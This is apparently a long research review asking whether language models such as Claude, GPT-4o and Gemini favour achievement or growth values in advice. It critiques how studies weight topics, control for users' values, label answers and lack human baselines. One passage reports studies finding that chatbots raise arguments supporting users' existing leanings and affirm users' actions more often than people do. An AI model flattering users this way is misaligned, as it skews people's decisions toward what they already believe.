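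The main argument for a fixed, neutral mix of prompts is that real use changes. Anthropic found that personal conversations rise from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. If achievement answers are more common in conversations about work, a score that follows real use would fall every weekend and rise again on Monday, even though the model hadn't changed. New users have a similar effect over longer periods. Anthropic found that 44% of the newest Claude users' conversations were personal, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. A fixed mix keeps these shifts out of the score. It also allows a fair comparison between Claude and ChatGPT, whose users ask for different things.

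Equal weighting has its own problem, because the result depends on how the evaluator divides the topics. With the nine domains in the guidance study, careers would get one-ninth of the weight, or 11%. If the evaluator split careers into job hunting, promotion and conflict at work, careers would make up three of eleven domains, or 27%. Neither division is obviously more neutral, and the choice could easily reflect what the evaluator finds interesting.

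Even with neutral weights, an average can't show whether a tendency persists across topics. Suppose two models are tested on nine equally weighted topics, one of which is careers. The first gives achievement answers to 90% of career questions and 10% of questions on every other topic, for an average of 18.9%. The second gives them to 19% of questions on every topic. Their averages are almost identical, even though the first model gives achievement answers far more often on careers than on other topics.

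Rates for each topic are more useful than a single score because they show whether achievement turns up where users haven't raised it. Anyone who wants to estimate how often users encounter it can reweight the rates to match real use. If the rates are high only for careers, retraining the model to talk less about achievement in general would do little for the people who hear about it most, because they are asking about careers.

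## What remains in real conversations after allowing for task, topic and users' values?

Two Anthropic studies of real conversations with Claude come closest to showing whether it expresses values that users haven't raised. *Values in the Wild*, by Huang and colleagues, recorded which values appear in Claude's answers and how they vary with the task and users' stated values. A follow-up in July 2026 controlled for task, topic and users' values before comparing three Claude models. Neither study was designed to detect an achievement default, so the evidence on it is indirect.

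### From 700,000 conversations to a list of values

Huang and colleagues started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the assistant in 91% of them.

The first step was to remove conversations that left little room for values. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, graded each conversation on how much subjective judgment the task required. Level 1 covers questions with one right answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", and level 2 covers explanations of established facts. At level 3 the answer depends on the person's circumstances, as with a workout routine or a marketing strategy. Level 4 covers questions with no correct answer, such as "Should I become a vegetarian?" Keeping only levels 3 and 4 left 308,210 conversations, or 44.0% of the sample.

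This filter changed the mix of questions. Haiku's instructions listed "Should I change careers?" and "How should I prioritize my life goals?" as examples of level 4, so the filter kept the life decisions that matter most here, but it also kept marketing plans and software design. In Anthropic's later count, people sought personal guidance in only about 6% of conversations, so most of the 44% was probably something else.

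Next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each remaining conversation and named the values in the assistant's messages, using one to four words for each. Its instructions told it to look for:

- values of the user that the assistant endorsed and helped the user to achieve
- values that the assistant promoted through its own choices and framing
- considerations that the assistant added to the user's own
- values implied by the way the assistant redirected a request.

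A separate prompt extracted the users' values, but only those that users stated outright.

Because of the first instruction, the count of Claude's values includes values that came from users. If someone says they want a promotion and Claude helps them get it, the labelling model should record ambition, or something like it, as one of Claude's values. This fits the researchers' definition of a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence the response. A high count for ambition could therefore come entirely from ambitious users.

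Writing on request causes a similar problem. Huang and colleagues say it is debatable whether "religious devotion" in a prayer that Claude writes for a user is Claude's value or only a feature of the text. The same doubt would apply to ambition in a cover letter.

The labelling model found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's messages and 2,483 in users' messages. The table gives the six values that appeared most often in Claude's messages, plus authenticity, the most common value among users:

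| Value | Share of conversations where Claude expressed it | Share where the user stated it |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 23.4% | at most 1.0% |
| professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| transparency | 17.4% | at most 1.0% |
| clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |

Claude's ten most common values do not include ambition, success or growth. The closest is "technical excellence", at 6.1%, which probably describes the quality of the work more than anyone's aims in life.

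This is weak evidence against a strong achievement default, because the ranking depends on how finely the labels divide the subject. The labelling model could have labelled one conversation "professional growth", another "career advancement" and a third "ambition". Achievement would then be split across many small entries, while "professionalism" was counted under one label. Three-quarters of the 3,307 values appeared less than 0.04% of the time, so many achievement-related labels could be among these rare values.

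### What counts as professionalism

An example published by Huang and colleagues shows what labels like "professionalism" and "efficiency" measure. A user asks an assistant to shorten the title of a product listing for fake desserts, and it does. The labelling model tagged the assistant's side of the conversation with helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence.

The researchers also used a stricter prompt, which counted only values the assistant stated explicitly and ignored the polite, professional manner expected of any assistant. For the same conversation, it returned "none". So a conversation can add to the totals for efficiency and competence even if the assistant never explicitly states a value.

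Professionalism is the same kind of label, so the 22.9% reflects how Claude does its work. It isn't evidence that Claude recommends the ambitious option or describes a good life as one of accomplishment.

Huang and colleagues considered leaving out the helpfulness expected of any assistant, but kept it because such service values make up a substantial part of what the assistant expresses. This suits a catalogue of every value in the answers, but someone testing whether a model favours achievement by default should set the service values aside.

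### How far the values depend on the task

Huang and colleagues measured how stable each value is with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A lower coefficient means a more stable value. If a value appeared in 10% of conversations for the average task, a coefficient of 1.23 would mean a standard deviation of 12.3 percentage points across tasks.

Transparency (1.23), helpfulness (1.30) and thoroughness (1.42) were the steadiest values across tasks, but their coefficients are all above 1, so even they vary a good deal. Professionalism was not among these three, but it was the second steadiest value (5.55) across the different values that users expressed.

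If models favoured achievement in general, achievement labels should appear at similar rates across tasks, yet none is among the labels whose rates vary least. But the rates of rare labels look uneven even when the labels are scattered at random. A label that appears 0.04% of the time occurs in only about 120 of the 308,210 conversations. The researchers sorted tasks into 458 mid-level groups, so at least 300 of them would contain no example of it. A fair test would have to pool all the labels related to achievement before measuring how much their combined rate varies across tasks.

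The researchers also tested which values are associated with which tasks. For each pair, they compared the number of times the value occurred with the number expected if value and task were unrelated:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p_value) × (1 − p_task))

O is the observed count, E is the expected count, and the two p terms are the value's share and the task's share of all observations. In a made-up example, 200 of 10,000 labels are "ambition" and 1,000 come from career advice. If ambition and career advice were unrelated, we would expect career advice to contain 200 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 20 of the ambition labels. If it contains 60, r is 40 / 4.2, or about 9.5. The researchers treated anything above 4.33 as significant, a strict threshold that allows for the large number of pairs they tested.

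Many real pairs passed easily. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were associated with relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" scored 24.55 for the analysis of controversial historical events. This is good evidence that many of Claude's values vary with the subject of the conversation, as the question-mix explanation predicts. Because the scores grow with sample size, they don't show how large the differences in rates are. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would raise the score in the invented example from 9.5 to about 30.

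This test could not have found an achievement default, because it detects values that are unusually common in particular tasks, and a general default would appear in all of them. If ambition made up 2% of the labels for careers, illness and gardening alike, the observed count would equal the expected count for every task, and every score would be zero.

### When the user and the model express the same value

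Value mirroring occurs when the same value appears in the user's message and in the model's answer. To measure it, Huang and colleagues needed to know the user's values, Claude's values and whether Claude had supported or resisted the user. Under their privacy rules, they could relate only two of these at a time. They therefore drew a second sample of 1.5 million conversations, kept the 641,900 subjective ones, and sorted them by how Claude responded before extracting the values.

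When users expressed a value, Claude mirrored it in 20.1% of supportive exchanges, 15.3% of those where it reframed the user's concern, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted.

Some matches would occur by chance, particularly for a value as common as professionalism. The published frequencies suggest that if users' values and Claude's were unrelated, at least one would match in at most roughly 11% of the conversations where the user stated a value, and probably in far fewer. The observed match rate of 20.1% therefore suggests that Claude's answers reflect what users say they care about.

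Mirroring captures only part of users' influence, so we can't conclude that Claude supplied the values in the four-fifths of supportive exchanges without mirroring. Claude often responds with a complementary value, such as accountability when the user values competence. An exchange in which the user wants "success" and Claude's answer is labelled "professional growth" would not count as mirrored either, because the labels differ.

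The patterns for growth and self-improvement are more informative about achievement. When Claude strongly supported users, it tended to express values such as professional or personal growth when they had expressed similar ones. In discussions of mental health and relationships, Claude was disproportionately likely to reframe what users said. These users often valued "self-improvement", while Claude's answers leaned towards values such as "emotional validation". A model that measured success by accomplishment could easily have emphasised it with these users, but Claude often emphasised other values.

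This is some evidence that the Claude models of early 2025 did not generally favour achievement by default. But it covers only the 6.6% of subjective conversations in which Claude reframed users' values. In many of the others, Claude may still have simply encouraged users who valued self-improvement.

### Four axes after the controls

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares values between Claude models and between languages. Anthropic first manually grouped the 3,307 values from the earlier study into 339 broader ones. It then sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample was split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pair of model and language.

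For each conversation, Claude marked which of the 339 values appeared in the assistant's answers and labelled the user's values, the task and the topic. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the labelling model was Sonnet 4.6 and the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026.

Anthropic then controlled for task, topic and users' expressed values, so that the results would reflect Claude's behaviour more than differences in what people asked. Its article lists these controls but doesn't give the calculation. The usual method is to predict how likely a value is to appear, given the task, the topic and the user's values, and then subtract that prediction from what happened.

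Suppose results orientation has a predicted chance of 40% in a conversation about a job application and 2% in one about a bereavement. If it appears in both, the remainders are 0.60 and 0.98. If it appears in neither, they are −0.40 and −0.02. Results orientation therefore counts for more when it appears in a conversation where it was less expected, which is necessary for detecting whether a model favours achievement by default.

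Anthropic used dimensionality reduction, a technique that finds groups of values that tend to appear together, to compress the 339 values into four axes:

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | encouragement, positive framing | accuracy, efficiency |
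| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance |
| Candor vs. Execution | honesty, intellectual humility | results orientation, optimization |

Together the axes capture 15% of the variation, which The Decoder specifies is the variation left after the controls. If the 339 values were unrelated and equally variable, any four of them would account for about 1.2%. The axes therefore describe real patterns, but the other 85% of the remaining variation could include a tendency to bring up achievement.

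The differences between models are small. The largest Anthropic reports is Opus 4.7's lean towards caution, at 0.24 standard deviations from the average conversation. Sonnet 4.6 leans 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, the opposite end of the same axis. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time (50% would mean no difference). By the same figures, the choice of model explains about 3% of the variation on this axis.

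### Where results orientation falls

"Results orientation" sounds like achievement, and it is one of the strongest contributors to the Execution end of the Candor vs. Execution axis. That end also includes optimization, action orientation and order. Anthropic describes the axis as a contrast between foregrounding uncertainty and producing a more polished and confident answer. A model at the Execution end gets on with the task, whether that is a business plan or a wedding seating plan.

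Results orientation sits opposite honesty and intellectual humility on this axis. If it meant achievement in Schwartz's sense, one would expect it to sit opposite values such as care or family, because in his theory achievement conflicts most with care for other people. The axis therefore looks much more like a difference in style than in life goals.

Efficiency, another label that a reader might connect with ambition, is on a different axis, at the Rigor end with accuracy. If a single preference for productivity drove both labels, they would probably have appeared together. The Decoder notes that both ends of the Candor vs. Execution axis could show up in the same conversation, so they aren't true opposites.

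Opus 4.6 leans towards Execution and Opus 4.7 towards Candor. Claude also leans towards Execution in Indonesian and towards Candor in Dutch, even with the controls in place. Anthropic doesn't know why languages differ, but suggests that professional writing may make up more of the training data in some languages than in others. If so, the training mix would have changed the model itself.

None of the four axes contrasts achievement with relationships, leisure or health. Such a contrast may exist among the 339 values, but it isn't one of the main ways Claude's answers vary once the controls are in place.

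### A default that all the models share would disappear

The controls make comparisons between Claude models fairer, but they can't show whether all the models favour achievement by default, because each model's position is measured from the average of a sample that contains only Claude. On Deference vs. Caution, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 lean 0.14 and 0.09 towards deference, while Opus 4.7 leans 0.24 towards caution. These add up to almost zero, as they must when each model supplies a third of the conversations and zero is the sample average.

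Suppose all three models brought up accomplishment in 30% of conversations about relationships, and human advisers would do so in 5%. The predicted rate for that topic would be 30%, because it is based on the models' own answers. Each model's difference from the prediction would then be zero, just as it would be if all three had a rate of 5%. The controls would therefore hide an achievement default shared by all three models.

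Anthropic wanted to know how its models differ, so it makes sense to remove whatever they have in common. Finding a shared default would require comparing them with something outside the Claude family, such as people's answers to the same questions.

### Controlling for too much, and for too little

Controlling for users' values works well if those values precede and influence the model's answer. But in a long conversation, the model can also influence the user. Someone might ask how to spend a free month, and the model might suggest setting some goals. If the user then writes "You're right, I want to make this month count", a labelling model could record productivity as the user's value. Researchers would then be controlling for a value that the model introduced.

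Statisticians warn against controlling for a result of the cause they are studying, because doing so can hide a real effect. In an invented example of how much this could hide, two models each have 1,000 conversations with users who don't mention achievement at the start. Model A raises it in 300 of them and Model B in 100, and 60% of the users who hear about it take it up.

| | Model A | Model B |
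|---|---|---|
| Conversations where the model raises achievement | 300 | 100 |
| Conversations where the user then expresses it too | 180 | 60 |
| Model's rate where the user expressed achievement | 100% | 100% |
| Model's rate where the user did not | 14.6% | 4.3% |

The true difference between the models is 20 percentage points. An evaluator who controls for users' values finds no difference in conversations where the user expressed achievement and a difference of 10.4 points where the user did not. The average, weighted by the number of conversations, is 9.1 points, so controlling for users' values removes more than half of a difference that came entirely from the models.

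The effect on Anthropic's results depends on how often users adopt values from Claude, which neither study measured. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture whose value came first. They often assume that users mainly influence Claude, since the user speaks first and Claude plays a supporting role. That assumption is reasonable for a single question and answer, but less so after ten exchanges. Labelling only the user's first message would remove most of the problem, although someone who talks to Claude every day may bring ideas from earlier conversations.

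The control can also remove too little. Using a prompt that counted only explicit statements, the 2025 study found users' values in 45.1% of subjective conversations. Using another that also counted strongly implied values, it found them in 64.3%. A control based on explicit statements would therefore miss users' values in roughly a fifth of these conversations. If someone describes a string of job interviews without saying that they want to succeed, Claude's encouragement might look like its own idea.

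Missing the users' unstated goals makes the model look more focused on achievement than it is, and counting goals that users adopted from the model as their own makes it look less focused on it. Without data on the order in which values appeared, there is no way to know which error is larger.

### Claude labels Claude

In both studies, a Claude model labelled the values in Claude's answers. Huang and colleagues warn that that model may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour because its own training emphasised helpfulness. They add that a Claude model may also understand the principles behind the answers better than an outsider would.

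The bias could produce too many achievement labels or too few. If Claude tends to treat difficulties as chances to improve, the labelling model might label an answer "professional growth" when it only offered practical help. It might also treat advice to set goals as common sense and leave it unlabelled. An achievement default shared by the model and its judge would then go unrecorded.

Human reviewers checked the 2025 labels on 80 conversations and agreed with them 98.8% of the time. But the reviewers could see the model's labels and reasoning while checking, and accepting a reasonable label is easier than noticing that a different one is missing. The study did not measure agreement between reviewers.

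The Decoder reports that for the 2026 study, Anthropic manually reviewed labels and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out a remaining bias between languages. Anthropic also points out that the model profiles match what its staff and users say about the models. The Decoder objects that Anthropic had itself described the models in those terms, so the match isn't an independent check.

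Using one judge for all three models distorts comparisons between them less than it distorts estimates of how often a value appears. If Sonnet 4.6 found results orientation too often by the same amount for every model, the excess would cancel out when Anthropic compared them. Such an error would remain in a figure such as the 22.9% for professionalism, or in an estimate of how often Claude brings up achievement. That estimate would need a second set of labels from people, or from a model that another company trained.

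## Do models still favour growth or achievement when the dilemma is not about a career?

If models favour growth or achievement only because the questions are about careers, the preference should fade when they advise on a friendship. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen and colleagues, February 2026) offers the most direct evidence, because it tested three models on the same kind of choice using dilemmas from four forums with different subjects.

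### From forum posts to winning rates

The dilemmas come from a larger collection of Reddit posts, made up to the end of 2022, that Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chatbot model, find posts in which someone faced exactly two options. It then described the options and wrote three benefits and three costs for each. Chen and colleagues used 5,728 of these dilemmas:

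| Forum | Dilemmas | Share | Most common clash of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskWomenAdvice | 3,095 | 54% | security vs. respect |
| r/CareerAdvice | 1,760 | 31% | stability vs. growth |
| r/FriendshipAdvice | 484 | 8% | security vs. connection |
| r/AskMenAdvice | 389 | 7% | security vs. respect |

Career advice is slightly more common in this sample than in the personal guidance people seek from Claude, where it makes up 26%. But the forum a post came from is only a rough guide to its topic. The dilemma about moving to a city or staying in a small town came from the women's forum, and other posts there are probably about jobs too. Friendship advice is the best test of how models respond to dilemmas that aren't about work, but it makes up only 8% of the sample.

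GPT-4o read each dilemma, including the costs and benefits, and named the core value behind each option. It named 2,288 different values, which the researchers grouped by similarity into 175 clusters, then 33, then four: Exploration & Growth, Achievement & Impact, Security & Stability, and Benevolence & Connection (called growth, achievement, security and care below). Two researchers checked 800 of the original labels, and both accepted 92% of them.

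GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash then read each post and chose one of the two options. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged.

To turn choices into preferences, Chen and colleagues calculated a winning rate for each pair of values i and j:

R_ij = (number of times the model prefers i to j) / (number of dilemmas in which i and j meet)

The overall winning rate of a value is the plain average of its rates against the other three:

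R_i = (R_ij + R_ik + R_il) / 3

Suppose growth is paired with security in 900 dilemmas and wins 540 (60%), with achievement in 80 and wins 32 (40%), and with care in 20 and wins 10 (50%). Growth wins 58.2% of the 1,000 dilemmas, but its overall winning rate is 50% because each opposing value counts equally. Having many dilemmas between growth and security therefore doesn't by itself raise growth's winning rate. The drawback is that the 20 dilemmas against care count as much as the 900 against security, so a few unusual posts can change the result.

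### Care comes last, and growth and achievement are close

Chen and colleagues list the differences between the winning rates. Every win for one value is a loss for another, so the four rates must average 50%, and the rates themselves follow from the differences:

| Value | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 55.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| Achievement | 50.5% | 55.1% | 52.9% |
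| Security | 51.0% | 48.0% | 51.5% |
| Care | 43.0% | 40.6% | 37.8% |

To test the differences, the researchers redrew the dilemmas at random 1,000 times and counted how often each difference disappeared or changed direction. The p-value is twice the share of redraws in which that happened, so p = 0.018 means about 9 of the 1,000.

Care scored significantly below each of the other values in all three models (p < 0.001). Growth scored above security, with p = 0.018 for GPT-4o and p < 0.001 for the other two.

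Growth and achievement did not differ significantly in any model (p = 0.05 for GPT-4o, 0.652 for DeepSeek and 0.066 for Gemini). A larger sample might show a difference in GPT-4o and Gemini, but in DeepSeek the two values are almost level. The pooled results therefore don't support a claim that models favour either value over the other. Achievement scored significantly above security only in DeepSeek (p = 0.002), and in GPT-4o it won about as often as it lost. The most consistent finding across the three models is that care ranked low.

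### Growth still beats care in friendship advice

Because pooling the forums could hide an effect of the question mix, the results for each forum are more informative. This table shows how many percentage points growth's overall winning rate is above care's:

| Forum | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 6.9 (p = 0.018) | 9.1 (p = 0.002) | 13.0 (p < 0.001) |
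| Career | 18.1 (p < 0.001) | 20.5 (p < 0.001) | 23.9 (p < 0.001) |
| Friendship | 33.7 (p < 0.001) | 34.5 (p = 0.01) | 32.5 (p = 0.01) |
| Men's | 16.2 (p = 0.036) | 14.1 (p = 0.10) | 19.0 (p = 0.01) |

Growth is ahead in all twelve cases, and its lead is statistically significant in eleven. The exception is DeepSeek in the men's forum, which is the smallest of the four forums. DeepSeek's gap there is larger than in the women's forum but less certain.

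The gap is widest in friendship advice, where one might expect care to do best. Care's winning rate there is 34% for GPT-4o, 29% for DeepSeek and 28% for Gemini, significantly lower than in the women's forum for all three. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because growth is in none of the friendship forum's five most common clashes, so its score is probably based on few dilemmas.

Achievement also scores higher than care outside career advice. In the friendship forum, it leads by 23 points for GPT-4o, 36 for DeepSeek and 35 for Gemini, with p-values of 0.002 to 0.004. DeepSeek favours achievement significantly over care in all four forums, Gemini in all but the men's forum, and GPT-4o only in the career and friendship forums.

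Other preferences depend much more on the forum. Growth is 13 to 18 points above security in career advice (p < 0.001 for every model), but within 2 points of it in the women's forum. Outside career advice, growth is significantly above security only for GPT-4o in friendship advice. Growth is significantly above achievement only in career advice, and only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

Growth's winning rate is higher in the career forum than in the women's forum, by 7.5 points for GPT-4o (p = 0.038), 7.8 for DeepSeek (p = 0.03) and 10.2 for Gemini (p = 0.006). Security's winning rate is lower in the career forum, by 5.8 points for GPT-4o (p = 0.04), 6.6 for DeepSeek (p = 0.026) and 9.2 for Gemini (p = 0.004). Achievement's winning rate doesn't differ significantly between any two forums.

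Six pairs of values, four forums and three models give 72 comparisons within forums. Chance alone would make about four of them significant at the 5% level, but 34 were. The lead of growth over care is unlikely to be due to chance across so many tests, though any single result with a p-value near 0.04 could be.

### What happens without the career dilemmas

Averaging the gaps across forums, with each forum weighted by its number of dilemmas, gives a rough idea of how much depends on career advice. Each cell shows the average gap in points with all four forums, then without the career forum:

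| Gap | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over care | 13.2 → 11.1 | 15.1 → 12.7 | 18.4 → 16.0 |
| Achievement over care | 8.1 → 7.4 | 14.8 → 14.4 | 16.1 → 16.9 |
| Growth over security | 6.8 → 3.9 | 6.9 → 3.3 | 5.7 → 0.5 |

(The averages for all four forums differ slightly from the pooled results, which give more weight to forums where the two values often meet.)

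Without career dilemmas, growth's lead over security shrinks by about half in two models and nearly disappears in Gemini. An evaluator who had left out career advice might not have reported that lead, so this finding depends heavily on the mix of questions.

Removing the career questions hardly changes the leads over care. This is the best available evidence that the leads don't come only from the mix of questions. It doesn't yet show that the models are disposed against care, because the dilemmas in all four forums could share some other feature that makes care lose.

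### How care could lose without the model undervaluing it

The gaps compare overall winning rates, which include each value's contests with the other two, so growth can lead care overall while losing to it directly. For example, growth might win 45% of its contests with care, 65% with security and 55% with achievement, for an overall rate of 55%. Care might win 55% against growth, 35% against security and 40% against achievement, for an overall rate of 43%. Growth would then be 12 points ahead, even though the model chose care more often when the choice was between the two. This could be happening in the friendship forum, where the most common clash is between security and connection, and care may be losing mostly to security.

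A more general problem is that the winning rate doesn't account for how good each option was in the case described. People who ask strangers whether to keep a friend are usually asking about one who lies to them, borrows money or ignores them for months. The option of staying close will usually get a label such as "loyalty", but a sensible adviser will often reject it. If 30% of the care options in a forum were plainly bad for the poster, and a model rejected all of those but split evenly on the rest, care would win 35% of the time, which is about how often GPT-4o chose it in friendship advice.

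Bhatia and colleagues use a standard model of decisions that makes the difficulty precise. It treats the worth of an option as a weighted sum of its attributes:

U(option) = Σ w_k × x_k

Here x_k is how much of attribute k the option offers, such as money, safety or closeness to family, and w_k is how much the chooser cares about it. Value researchers want to know the weights, but a choice depends on both the weights and the attributes. If care options rarely win, the model could be giving care little weight, or those options could have offered little worth having. Every option was coded for 207 attributes. Chen and colleagues reduced each option to one label, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

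In an older test, the same problem works against ambition. For *DAILYDILEMMAS*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write moral dilemmas, then drew 80 from each of 17 topics. Some values still appeared far more often than others. Among the virtues they took from Aristotle, truthfulness accounted for more than half of the appearances, courage for 22% and patience for 12%. To compare models fairly, they subtracted the number of times a model rejected a value from the number of times it chose it, then divided by the value's total appearances. A virtue chosen in 60 of 100 appearances would score (60 − 40) / 100, or 20%.

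After this adjustment, all six models, which are now several generations old, disfavoured ambition. But one of the dilemmas is whether to stay late at work for a promotion or keep a promise to help with childcare. A model could choose childcare because that option keeps a promise, regardless of how much weight it gives to promotion. The ambitious option is often a temptation in dilemmas written as moral tests, while the caring option may often involve a bad relationship in questions from advice forums. Neither dividing by the number of appearances nor giving each opponent equal weight corrects for how the options are presented.

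### The poster may already have chosen

Someone who asks whether to leave a small town has probably been thinking about leaving. If the post makes that clear, a model can pick leaving, the growth option, simply by agreeing with the poster.

Bhatia and colleagues acknowledged that some people may post to confirm a decision they have already made, but replied that the rules of r/Advice, their main source, forbid posts seeking validation. That doesn't resolve the concern for the 2026 study, because Chen and colleagues excluded r/Advice as too general. Research on human advice also suggests that people often reveal what they think. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found that people asking for a quantity, such as a price, included their own estimate between 20% and 50% of the time. It is unknown whether people asking about friends do so as often.

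Chatbots respond to hints about which way a user is leaning. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on problems such as how to invest or how much to give away, then let some of them discuss the problem with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 54 other models, which were about as sycophantic on average. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

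Suppose 65% of posters lean towards the growth option, and a model with no preference of its own sides with the poster 80% of the time. The model would choose growth in (0.65 × 0.80) + (0.35 × 0.20) = 59% of the dilemmas, slightly below growth's actual winning rate of 60% to 63% in career advice.

This explanation works only if the people posting lean away from care, and nobody has measured which way they lean. Many people who write about a difficult friend may be hoping for a reason to stay. Researchers could label each post for the writer's preference, then compare the models' choices on posts that lean in opposite directions, to see how much of the pattern comes from models agreeing with the writer.

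### What the label leaves out

Chiu and colleagues labelled each action with several values, since one option can serve more than one. In one of their dilemmas, which *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses as an example, a woman called Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. The labels for disclosure include honesty, courage and compassion, and those for silence include independence and privacy. If each action had only one label, disclosure might or might not count as care, depending on which label was chosen.

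In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4o also used a list of costs and benefits to name the values, but none of the three models saw that list when they made their choices. Suppose the list for a move abroad mentioned learning a language, while the post complained mainly about rent. GPT-4o might label the move "personal growth", and a model that chose the move to save money would then add to growth's score.

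The accuracy checks don't remove this concern. Reviewers judged about 90% of the costs and benefits identified by Bhatia and colleagues' system to be accurate, but they reviewed posts from r/Advice, not from the four forums in the later study. The 92% approval of GPT-4o's labels shows that the labels described the options reasonably, but not that the models chose options because of those values.

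GPT-4o might also have given more flattering labels to options it liked, which would make its own preferences look stronger. The results show no sign of this, since the pooled gap between growth and care is smaller for GPT-4o than for the other two models.

### Would people choose differently?

Even if the models do favour growth over care in these dilemmas, people might favour it just as much. Chen and colleagues had no human baseline, and Bhatia and colleagues collected people's choices for only 16 dilemmas, all from r/Advice.

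Reddit users seem readier than models to recommend leaving a relationship. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' advice on 11,565 r/relationship_advice posts with each post's top-voted comment. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more language about leaving than staying, the comments scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving, many of them about infidelity or controlling partners, the top comments scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57.

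If the same held for friendship advice, the forum's members would reject the caring option even more often than the models did. Care's low winning rate would then be due to the situations people post about, not a peculiarity of language models. But van Nuenen warns that this forum is an extreme standard, because votes reward blunt advice, and that friends and family would probably be gentler. The four models were also small and inexpensive, and they wrote their advice freely instead of choosing between two options. Someone who leaves a controlling partner is usually seeking safety, so the comparison is better evidence about care than about growth.

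*Knowing But Not Doing* compares people and models more directly. It uses 3,000 Reddit scenarios, divided equally among careers, finance, education, relationships and ethics. For each scenario, two language models each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's ten values. The people and models tested then chose among four actions at a time. The average value profile of ten models correlated at 0.99 with that of 47 Americans, so the models ranked the values in nearly the same order as the average participant. This suggests that people share any preference the models have for growth or achievement in these scenarios.

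However, a correlation can't show whether the models' preferences are as strong as people's. A model could favour every popular value twice as heavily as people do and still have a correlation of 1 with them, and the models' profiles were more pronounced than the human average. The models' profiles also agreed almost perfectly with one another, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Someone whose priorities are far from average would therefore get much the same advice from any of the ten models.

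The models' choices also varied with the topic. Their profiles for relationships and ethics formed one group, and those for careers, finance and education formed another. Chen and colleagues similarly found that what a model favours depends partly on the subject, with a shift between growth and security across the forums they used.

Models and people can agree on average but still differ in particular cases. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) compared people with six older models on 30 everyday tasks. Every model differed significantly from the people on 21 of them. A useful baseline for the Reddit dilemmas would therefore need human choices on the same posts, not just a similar average from other data.

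The models in these comparisons are no longer recent, but *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on ten personal dilemmas presented as coming from people in ten countries. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first), and the study compared these scores with answers to the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for a wife under pressure to give up her career (1.85 points), an arranged marriage (1.78) and an unhappy marriage (1.44). For an employee who disagreed with a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

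Personal choice belongs with growth in Chen and colleagues' categories, so this is some evidence that newer models also favour growth outside work. The evidence is tentative because there are only ten dilemmas and the survey questions only loosely match them. For example, the study compared advice about an arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce. Several of the dilemmas also state what the user wants. The wife writes that she does not want to give up her career, so a model that simply took her side would get a high score. Agreeing with the user can't explain all the results, though, because the employee was just as certain of being right and the models still advised caution.

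The study offers little evidence that models favour achievement. In the dilemma that sets professional success most directly against community, a user must choose between presenting their work at a major event and joining their family at a religious festival. The advice was within 0.04 points of what the survey predicted.

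## Do questionnaires, forced choices and open answers give the same value ranking?

Achievement ranks near the bottom when language models rate ready-made answers to real people's questions. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models this way, and most favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over achievement, power and tradition. In the Reddit dilemmas, by contrast, achievement ranked above care, which came last.

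A model with a general tendency to favour achievement should rank it first whether it fills in a questionnaire, picks one of two options or writes freely. If its ranking changes with the format, an achievement score describes the model only under the conditions of the test that produced it.

### How people's ratings link an answer to a value

Han and colleagues selected 104 questions that could bring out different values. Some came from collections of chatbot conversations, and the rest came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and from the newspaper advice column Dear Abby. Because of this selection, personal development, relationships and ethics came up often and technology rarely. GPT-4o then wrote five answers to each question, 520 in all.

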